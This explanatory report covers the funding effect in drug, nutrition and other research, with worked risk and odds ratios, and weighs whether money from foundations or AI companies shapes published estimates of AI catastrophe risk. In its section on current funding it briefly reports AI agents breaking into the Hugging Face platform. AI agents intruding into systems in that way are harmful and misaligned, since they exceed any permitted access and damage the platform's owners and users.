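# The funding effect in research and its bearing on estimates of catastrophic risk

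## The funding effect and how it is measured

The funding effect is the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. The best-known evidence comes from drug trials, where researchers have compared company-funded studies with others since the 1980s. Similar comparisons exist for tobacco, chemicals and food. A sponsor is any party that pays for research or employs the researcher. Sponsors in these comparisons are usually companies, but foundations, governments and campaigns can be sponsors too.

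People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) or a pandemic also depend on salaries and grants, and some of that money comes from parties with a stake in the answer. It is harder to tell whether the money shifts their estimates than whether it shifts the results of drug trials. A drug trial produces a count of patients who got better, but an estimate of catastrophic risk is a judgment, and there is very little data to check it against.

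### Where the idea came from

Tom Jefferson, in an essay for the James Lind Library, an online history of how doctors learned to test treatments fairly, traces suspicion of a funding effect to 1917 and the first empirical work on it to 1980. In 1917 Torald Sollmann, a member of the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, complained that drug firms based their claims on clinical reports they kept secret. Sollmann wrote that doctors who collaborated were mostly helping in "establishing the commercial value of the article". In 1980 Elina Hemminki examined 566 reports of trials of psychotropic drugs that companies had sent to the licensing authorities of Sweden and Finland. Hemminki found that results were cherry-picked and that trials reporting harms were less likely to be published in a journal.

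Hemminki examined which of their studies companies published. Researchers began comparing one funder's studies with another's a little later, and for that they needed papers that named their funders. The *New England Journal of Medicine* began to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest in 1984, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* followed in 1985. *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2010) reports that the share of science and medical journals with such a rule rose from 16% in a 1997 survey to about 85% in a 2009 survey.

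Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University, used the phrase "funding effect" in the title of a 2005 law-journal article. In a 2010 article, he defined it as "an outcome in which commercial sponsorship of research influences its findings", which makes sponsorship the cause by definition. *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) is more careful. It describes the effect as a statistical correlation between funding source and outcome, "merely a symptom of the factors that could be responsible", and says social scientists should not take bias as the default explanation. Krimsky dated the first comparisons by funder to the early 1990s in the 2010 article and to the mid-1980s in the 2012 one. The mid-1980s date looks right, because the James Lind Library's *Additional Methods* includes a 1986 entry on funding source and the outcome of clinical trials in its list of landmark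 papers on sponsor bias.

The later usage is safer, and it distinguishes the funding effect from a stronger notion, sponsorship bias. According to the philosopher of science Reutlinger (2020), a study suffers from sponsorship bias only if a financially interested sponsor paid for it and its outcome is systematically wrong in the direction of that sponsor's interests. Establishing sponsorship bias therefore requires knowing the right outcome, whereas a funding effect can be established by counting outcomes across groups of studies. *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, a trade article, quotes Krimsky as saying that the effect holds "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale", so nobody can infer from it that a given company-funded paper is mistaken.

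### Counting favourable studies

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes the usual way to measure the funding effect. The analyst collects the trials in one area of medicine or for one class of drugs, sorts them by declared funder, records whether each favoured the product, and compares the groups. Researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

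A recent study from outside medicine shows the steps in detail. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, searched two databases for papers from 2014 to 2023 on the health effects of eating meat, and kept 500. They coded a paper as having industry ties if an author worked for the meat industry or an organisation friendly to it, if an author declared a conflict of interest involving meat, or if the industry paid for the work. They found ties in 78 papers and none in 323, and could not tell for the other 99. They counted a conclusion as favourable if it contained nothing negative about the meat in question and pointed to a health benefit, extra nutritional value, or the absence of an expected harm. The reviewers classified the conclusions before they knew who had paid, so that their suspicions could not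 bias the coding. Conclusions were favourable in 54 of the 78 papers with ties and 28 of the 323 without.

Each of these steps involves a choice that affects the result. Without the 99 unclear papers, 23 of which were favourable, papers with ties were about 8 times as likely to be favourable as the rest. Counting the unclear papers as papers without ties lowers the figure to 5.7.

The code for the funder is also crude, because "industry-funded" can mean that a company only paid for a study or that it controlled the whole study. Of the 63 papers with meat-industry money, only three declared that the funder took an active part in design or analysis. In medicine, by contrast, Sismondo argues that companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the trials they sponsor. The current reporting guideline for randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*,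 tells authors to describe the funder's exact role as well as its name, which should help with future comparisons.

Another source of distortion is publication bias, which arises because some results are published and others are not. If a company does not publish its disappointing trials, its published ones will look favourable as a group even if it reports the data from each one honestly.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

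Suppose that 60 of 100 sponsored studies are favourable, compared with 45 of 100 other studies. The risk ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 0.60 / 0.45 = 1.33, so a sponsored study is a third more likely to be favourable. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome was usually an illness.

The odds ratio makes the same comparison with odds, the number of favourable studies for each unfavourable one. The sponsored group has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the other group has odds of 45 to 55, or 0.82, so the odds ratio is 1.83. Both measures are standard, and *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) lists both for outcomes that either happen or do not. Reading 1.83 as "83% more likely" is a mistake, because the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when the outcome is rare, and the gap grows as the outcome becomes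 more common. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) warn in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* that the odds ratio can substantially overestimate the risk ratio once the outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases.

| Comparison | Sponsored, favourable | Other, favourable | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
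| Same shares, 100 times rarer | 60 of 10,000 | 45 of 10,000 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Teimouri and colleagues, ties against no ties | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 | 8.0 | 23.7 |

Favourable conclusions are usually common enough in this literature that an odds ratio differs noticeably from a ratio of probabilities. Teimouri and colleagues adjusted their odds ratio for study design and a quality score, and got 16.4, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 7.5 to 35.8. Their abstract describes this as "16 times more likely". Papers with industry ties cannot have been 16 times more likely to be favourable in the ordinary sense, because 9% of papers without ties were favourable and 16 times 9% is 144%. The association is very strong on either measure. But the adjustment did not account for which meat or health outcome each paper studied. An industry that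 paid for studies of protein and left cancer to others would produce a high ratio without altering any findings.

Both ratios count how many studies have results on the sponsor's side of a threshold, so they don't measure how far a sponsor shifts a result. A small shift moves many studies across the threshold if many are close to it, while a large shift may barely change the ratios if few are.

### Data, conclusions and probabilities

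In a hypothetical trial, 30% of patients on a new drug relapse, compared with 33% on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those percentages are the data. The researchers' stated conclusion may be that the drug "shows promise" or that it failed. If asked informally, one of them might give a subjective probability, such as a 70% chance that the drug works.

A sponsor could shift the data, the wording of the conclusions, or the number a researcher would give at the dinner table, without changing the other two. It can influence the data in advance through the choice of comparison drug, dose, patients or trial length, which makes a favourable result more likely. It can then influence the wording to make the conclusion more favourable. Reviews of drug studies often count results and conclusions separately. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports a risk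 ratio of 1.27 for favourable efficacy results and 1.34 for favourable conclusions. Teimouri and colleagues coded only conclusions, so their figures cannot show whether the data differed too. Hardly anyone records the dinner-table number because it is irrelevant to a drug trial, but it is often the main product of work on catastrophic risk.

A subjective probability is a number stating how likely a person thinks an event is, given without a long record of similar events. Insurers can estimate fire risk by counting past house fires. Records of past pandemics help in estimating the risk of ordinary ones, but help far less with an engineered pathogen that kills a large part of humanity. For AI, there is no past catastrophe to count. Someone who puts the chance of one at 10% thinks it is about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of them red. A person's probability that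 AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is informally called p(doom). Two people with the same view of the world can still give different figures if one counts only extinction, or only catastrophes this century.

Such numbers come from several kinds of source, and money can enter each at a different place.

- Individual statements, in an interview, a talk or a blog post. The speaker picks the question and the occasion, and people with striking numbers may speak up more.
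- Surveys, such as those of AI researchers, which put one question to many people. The result depends on the wording and on who replies.
- Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing probabilities or quantities out of experts. The organisers choose the experts, define the event precisely, often train the participants on questions with known answers, and combine the replies by a rule they have fixed beforehand. Whoever pays for the exercise may have a say in the choice of experts.
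- Forecasting panels, whose members typically have a scored record on short-range questions and revise their numbers over several rounds of argument. A good record on next year's elections is some evidence of skill, but nobody knows how much of it carries over to events without precedent.

Comparing these figures takes some care because most of them are small. Adding one percentage point to a 50% risk makes little difference, but adding one to a 0.1% risk multiplies it by eleven. Analysts therefore often use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an event, because multiplying the odds by a given factor always changes the log-odds by the same amount. Multiplying the odds by 1.83, for example, raises a probability of 1% to 1.8%, 5% to 8.8% and 50% to 65%. The factor comes from the worked example above and is only illustrative, since a ratio between counts of favourable drug studies does not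 measure how far a sponsor shifts anyone's probability estimate.

### The links from drug trials to p(doom)

An argument from the drug evidence to estimates of catastrophic risk depends on four assumptions. If any of them is false, drug trials are not evidence about those estimates, although money might still shift the estimates in a way that drug trials do not show.

1. **The association is causal.** Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look good, and those trials would then come out well with nobody bending anything. This is a case of selection: a difference between groups that arises from who joins, gets hired or gets funded, with nobody changing their mind. Comparing trials of the same drugs removes some of that doubt. Oostrom (2024) gives the example of two antidepressants, Wyeth's Effexor and Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in twelve of the fourteen trials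 that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding.

2. **The effect does not depend on a commercial product.** A foundation that pays for research on AI risk has nothing to sell. Jefferson holds that the origins of sponsorship bias are not only commercial, but concedes that the evidence comes mostly from commercial trials, because the bias is harder to study elsewhere.

3. **The effect survives, or grows, where data are thin.** It is easy to suppose that it must grow, since fewer facts leave more room for interpretation. Yet a weak comparison drug, a convenient dose and an unpublished trial are all ways of working on data. In a field with no trials a sponsor has none of these tools, and would have to influence judgment directly or choose whose judgment gets heard.

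4. **The effect operates on experts' probabilities.** Studies of the funding effect code papers, and a paper's conclusion need not match what its author privately believes. The closer parallel is the allegiance effect, a shift in an expert's judgment towards the side that hired the expert. Looking for one in p(doom) also requires knowing which number the sponsor would like. With a drug that is obvious. An AI company might want a low figure to keep regulators away, or a high one because it makes the product sound powerful.

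## Three views of how money affects catastrophe estimates

The argument over who pays for AI-risk research intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about human extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of catastrophe, and that some put them at 10%, 20% or far higher. Some critics think charitable foundations have pushed these estimates up. Others blame AI companies, but disagree about whether the companies exaggerate the danger or play it down. Defenders of the estimates think researchers would give similar ones whoever paid them.

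### Foundations push the estimates up

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that work on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly final disaster) and tracing their donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She had traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages using evidence and reason to do the most good. These donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Together they had given more than $1 billion, with Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, "by far" the largest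 giver. Weiss-Blatt concluded that this was a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one. In October 2026 she published a new map, *Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money Behind the AI Existential Risk Ecosystem*.

Totals like these mix several kinds of spending. The ecosystem Weiss-Blatt maps includes university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and the 2025 figure covers both studying existential risk and reducing it. A grant to a lab that looks for flaws in AI models counts the same as a grant to a group that campaigns for a moratorium, and much of the work never produces a probability of catastrophe. A spending total also doesn't measure how far the money moved anyone's estimate, just as a drug company's research budget doesn't measure how far its trial results are from the truth.

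In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had made Americans distrust AI. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that technology had drastically improved human well-being, that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The spokesperson rebutted the charge of hostility to technology but did not address whether the foundation's grants affect what its grantees believe.

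The polling gap is weak evidence for Sacks's claim. China and the United States also differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, and a question about benefits and harms is a poor measure of beliefs about extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. If Adelstein is right, the donors have had little success spreading their fears to the public.

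The case for a funding effect is stronger among specialists, because donors pay many of their salaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how rich donors from the tech industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading leading institutions that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The spending created a supply of trained people who found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Anyone who asks "AI safety experts" for their p(doom) will probably reach some people whose careers began with this money. Selection alone could raise the typical answer if people who found the risk plausible could make a living working on it while doubters took other jobs.

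More recently, donors have started paying to reach a larger audience. The advocacy group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for news coverage of AI.

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he agreed that safety organisations such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This concedes a lot to Weiss-Blatt, who describes a movement built from above. But most research fields depend on funders, so dependence alone doesn't show that the risk estimates are too high.

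A foundation's preferred estimate is also less obvious than it seems. Berger recalled that his organisation took up AI about ten years ago because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". By that reasoning, a 2% risk would have justified the early grants, so the foundation didn't need the estimate to be 20%. An estimate near zero would be unwelcome, though, and a rising one makes the early grants look "quite prescient", as Berger put it. So a foundation has some interest in high estimates, but a weaker and vaguer one than a drug company has in a successful trial.

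Open Philanthropy paid people to examine the beliefs behind its AI spending. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes joining a team with this task in 2019 and later leading it. One early summary of the hypotheses the team examined was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A critic can object that the sponsor employed the people who judged whether its programme made sense. A defender can answer that few sponsors pay for such a check. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether the team could have reported that AI was distant and harmless and still kept its budget, and nobody knows that.

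### Companies distort the estimates

AI companies have products to sell, so critics of company money start from a plainer interest. They disagree about which way it pushes.

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which lists three motives that critics have attributed to the companies. First, saying that an AI could kill everyone implies that it is good enough to run a customer's office. Second, newspaper coverage of extinction leaves less space for stories about plagiarism or water use. Third, if governments believe AI is that dangerous, they may reserve it for a few large firms with political connections and ban everyone else.

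The sales motive has some support. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst at the credit-rating firm S&P answered "No" when asked whether they cared about the AI apocalypse. Axios added that a reputation for existential danger was, if anything, a point in the companies' favour, because other companies and governments that might have put off buying AI would have to buy it to defend themselves against AI. This shows that a company can profit from fear of its product, but not whether executives raise their estimates for that reason.

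Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, makes the most elaborate version of the argument about shutting out rivals, based on regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit (Bass 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an outside evaluator. Bass reports that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He says the foundation is also the main source of money for the organisations that fund METR and for those that fund the Tarbell Center, which publishes articles about AI danger in the national press. Bass argues that a rise in Anthropic's value would therefore pay for more warnings, which would create demand for regulation that suits Anthropic, without anyone having to plan it.

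The figures are Bass's own, from what Bass calls an audit. Even if they are right, the argument has two gaps. First, owning shares in a company gives a foundation an interest in the company's success, but it does not put the foundation's grantees "on Anthropic's payroll". Second, Anthropic's share value, the volume of warnings and the abilities of AI models all grew over the same months, so people who were reacting only to the models would also have become more alarmed.

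Matthew Petti makes a more modest claim in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026). He argues that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. This could be true even if every warning about superintelligence were sincere and accurate.

Anthropic's defence, as its president Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026), is that its business and research teams run separately and that it wants to be open when research finds that "AI is doing bad things". Separate management should reduce day-to-day pressure on researchers. It does less about the incentive created by shared ownership, because researchers who own stock still benefit when its price rises.

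Tyler Johnston, writing in the newsletter Model Republic, thinks industry money influences the other side of the debate. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law can replace regulation. All nine spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the industry supports. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups also spread the warnings, but says the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

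Johnston searched for accounts that pushed this message, so his sample can't show what share of scepticism about AI risk comes from the industry. Some of the heavy posters had no known industry ties, and a few were left-wing critics who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. The spike is also ambiguous, since a resignation post with 173 million views would have provoked a burst of replies even without coordination.

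The political money is easier to document. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on US elections. It aimed to discourage AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and pro-safety committees had become a major source of election money.

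A donor can oppose regulation while holding almost any view of the risk, so none of this is direct evidence about estimates. Tobacco companies denied harms that they privately recognised. To draw a close parallel, a critic would need to show that AI executives publicly deny a catastrophe that they privately expect. The industry's position is also hard to summarise, since Brockman paid for a campaign against regulation while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed work on ways of "pacing" AI development. Unless critics say beforehand which estimate a given company wants, they can attribute any estimate, high or low, to its money.

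### Funding explains little

Alexander calls all the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

As evidence from outside experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning about AI in 2023. This is good evidence against the hype story, because an academic with no stake in an AI company gains little from making its products sound powerful.

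Alexander's examples are much weaker evidence against Weiss-Blatt, whose argument concerns foundations. A researcher can be free of company money and still live on a grant from Coefficient Giving. The examples include Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI to found nonprofits, and nonprofits generally need donors. Alexander's list also includes only people who are worried. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, is not worried, and he runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Alexander mentions this in passing, but it is what we would expect if money led people to play down the risk. Three famous people can't settle the matter either way, and no list of names can support his broader statement that company staff are "no more likely to raise the alarm" than outsiders, because that is a claim about rates.

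The argument from early belief is better documented. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on superintelligence, discussed strategy for the risk from it. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei was already worried about an arms race between AI developers. The computer scientist David Krueger made the same point in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca. He called the idea that the concerns are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because they go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

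Amodei's record makes it very unlikely that a salary or shareholding first caused his worry, but it doesn't rule out selection. If donors, investors and employers favoured people who already took the risk seriously, those people would now lead the organisations whose estimates the public hears, and each could truthfully say that they had always held that view. A person's estimate can also change after they first become worried. Someone who put the risk at 2% in 2013 and at 20% in 2026 may have taken it seriously throughout, but money could have contributed to the increase, as could progress in AI.

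Alexander also points to people who risked or gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon, in Alexander's estimate, probably gave up millions. Both had a financial incentive to stay quiet, so their choices are strong evidence that they meant what they said.

A sincere estimate is not necessarily an independent one, however. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and that he left two months before his equity vested. But Goertzel says Coxon belonged to an organised group that shared this fear before he worked at either OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, his resignation is weak evidence of how a neutral person would react to seeing the inside of an AI lab. The public also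 hears from an unrepresentative sample of the people who leave. An engineer who resigns because the danger seems overblown has no urgent reason to announce it, and probably wouldn't get 173 million views.

The claim that a plot would be stupid depends on whether the warnings hurt the companies, and recent evidence is mixed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes some of the harm. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to pause its stock-market listing, citing the company's own warnings. Two months earlier the investor Gavin Baker had complained that Amodei's warnings were feeding public hostility to AI and opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the hostility was a serious problem but came mainly from a lack of trust. The harm has so far been small. The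 pension funds held only about $7 million of their more than $325 billion indirectly in Anthropic, and the listing went ahead on November 19. Alexander can still reasonably argue that fear is an unreliable way to sell software, but the warnings have plainly not been ruinous.

### Who pays now

The sources of money are becoming hard to tell apart. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion since 2011, most of it from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Much of the money goes to global health and animal welfare, but its AI grants are still large for the field. Redwood Research, for example, received $36 million in November 2025. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to analyse the breach.

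Some people who fund scrutiny of AI companies also own part of those companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, gives the example of Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies. The article concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but notes that a similar arrangement in the drug industry would have to be disclosed.

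The next wave of money will come from the AI companies themselves. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, that roughly half of its employees take part in a donation-matching scheme, and that a nonprofit foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will also put 5% of its shares into its own fund, subject to stockholder approval, and may add another 2% for each 50% rise in its value above a baseline. It has ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political giving, and its AI safety research will stay inside the company.

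If Anthropic and OpenAI both list and donors spend a tenth of the new assets each year, Berger expects about $40 billion a year in extra giving across all causes. Anthropic has now listed. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two most likely channels for the money, along with OpenAI's foundation. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) infers that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. People in the field also worry about this. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) listed questions for a strategy meeting, including what would happen to safety funding if the value of the AI companies collapsed. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were both heavily exposed.

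Coefficient Giving has taken one step to separate its financial interests from its policy work. From now on, it will give the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, any equity it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so that its policy work stays "credibly independent" (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). But the commitment applies to equity from Coefficient Giving's own investments, so it would not remove the existing Good Ventures stake that Bass describes, and it does nothing about donors whose fortunes are in Anthropic stock.

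Weiss-Blatt would count a grant funded by Anthropic shares as philanthropic money, while Bass would count it as company money. It is also unclear what risk estimate such a donor would prefer. Their giving would look misguided if the accepted risk were close to zero, but the shares that fund it would lose most of their value if the risk were high enough to bring about a moratorium. The donor might be most comfortable with an estimate somewhere in between.

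### Where the views part

Each explanation predicts something about who gives which estimates, and researchers could in principle check the predictions. A dash means that the explanation makes no prediction.

| Comparison of estimates | Foundations inflate them | Companies exaggerate | Companies play danger down | Funding explains little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grantees against similar researchers without grants | Grantees higher | – | – | About equal |
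| Company staff in public against outside experts | – | Staff higher | Staff lower | About equal |
| The same person before and after taking the money | Rises after a grant | Rises after joining | Falls after joining | No change due to the money |
| Company staff in public against the same staff in private | – | Public higher | Public lower | About equal |

The third comparison matters most for the dispute between Weiss-Blatt and Alexander. If foundations mostly picked people who were already worried, grantees would give higher estimates than other researchers, but their estimates would not rise after the grant. Weiss-Blatt would then be right that money had changed which views dominate the field, and Alexander would be right that the people who hold those views did not get them from a sponsor.

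## Drug trials: does funding cause the favourable result?

Different sponsors often pay for trials of the same drug, so researchers can compare that drug's results across sponsors. The most careful study of this kind, on psychiatric drugs, found that a drug's advantage over its comparators looks about 50% larger when its own manufacturer sponsors the trial. Much of that difference probably arises because companies left some trials unpublished. Across medicine the effect looks smaller, and for statins there may be none.

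### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published its current review of the subject in 2017. Andreas Lundh and four co-authors reviewed 75 papers rather than individual trials. Each paper had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo. A study counted as company-sponsored if the manufacturer ran it or paid for any part of it. Lundh's team pooled the results of papers that had measured the same thing.

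| What the papers compared | Papers pooled | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

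If 50 of 100 independent studies favour a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies do. Lundh's team rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The interval for results on harms, 0.64 to 2.93, is compatible with a large difference in either direction, so the four papers provide almost no evidence on whether the two groups differ, although the team describes their results as similar.

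An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reported a much higher figure, an odds ratio of 4.05 (confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51). Part of the difference arises because this is an odds ratio rather than a risk ratio. If half of the independent studies were favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would correspond to a risk ratio of about 1.6.

Reviewers normally judge a trial's methods with a standard checklist called a risk-of-bias assessment. It covers whether patients were allocated at random, whether staff could foresee the next allocation, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out outcomes that had been measured. Company-sponsored trials did about as well as others on these items, and better on blinding. Similarly, none of the 13 studies of methods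 in the 2003 review reported that company-funded research was of poorer quality. Ordinary carelessness or misconduct therefore doesn't explain the gap.

Lundh's team concluded that manufacturers' sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, through a bias that the checklist cannot detect. Such a bias is plausible, because the checklist has no item for a weak comparison drug or for the number of similar trials that the company never published. But the checklist also has no item for whether the drug was good, and the pooled figures compare different drugs, so they establish the association very well but the causal claim needs other evidence.

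### Innocent explanations

Companies may get more favourable results because they test better drugs. In a hypothetical case, good drugs get favourable results in 70% of trials and mediocre drugs in 40%, whoever pays. Companies fund 100 trials, 90 of them on good drugs, while universities and governments fund 100 trials, 40 of them on good drugs. The companies then get 67 favourable results and the others get 52, a risk ratio of 1.29. That is close to the figure in the Cochrane review, even though no funder in this example influenced the results.

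The timing of trials could have a similar effect. The average late-stage trial costs $35 million, so companies have a strong reason to drop weak candidates beforehand. A funder that pays mostly for late trials will see more successes than one that pays for early tests of new ideas.

Trial size is a third possible explanation, because a larger trial is more likely to show that a real difference is statistically significant, but the evidence for it is poor. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024) describes a survey of trials in three major medical journals, which found that company-funded trials were smaller than other trials. The company-funded trials also more often used a placebo as the comparator and a surrogate as the main outcome, meaning a measurement such as a blood test that stands in for what patients care about. Both choices can make success easier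 to reach without making the result wrong. For example, a trial can correctly find that a drug beats a placebo without showing whether it beats the drug doctors already prescribe.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with most of these explanations by comparing trials only with other trials of the same drugs. She started from two large reviews that had tried to find every double-blind randomised trial, published or unpublished, of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. After she dropped trials with missing information, 586 remained. Her main analysis uses the 509 that were published.

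She then coded each trial arm, meaning a group of patients who get the same treatment, as sponsored or unsponsored. An arm counted as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial, if an author worked for or declared a conflict of interest with that company, or if the data came from the company's website. One trial can therefore have both sponsored and unsponsored arms. Just under half of all arms were sponsored.

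She measured efficacy for antidepressants as the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks, and for antipsychotics as the average change on a symptom scale. She converted both measures to a common scale and compared each arm with the placebo in the same trial or, if there was none, with the least effective drug.

In trials that paroxetine's manufacturer sponsored, for example, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other placebo trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is the difference between these advantages, or 14 points. The estimate was positive for four of the five drugs compared with a placebo in this way, and for 27 of the 37 sets of drugs compared with one another.

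Across all the pairs, a drug came out 0.17 standard deviations better when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. That is about half the average advantage of an arm over its comparator, which was 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, from a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best drug in its trial, from a base of 39%.

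One pair of drugs is not enough to settle whether funding causes the favourable result. Effexor won most of its trials against Prozac when Wyeth alone paid, but only three of the trials had other funding, so a gap as large as the one Oostrom found would arise in Wyeth's favour by chance about one time in eight. The trials also enrolled different kinds of patients, with some using outpatients in Portugal and others inpatients in France.

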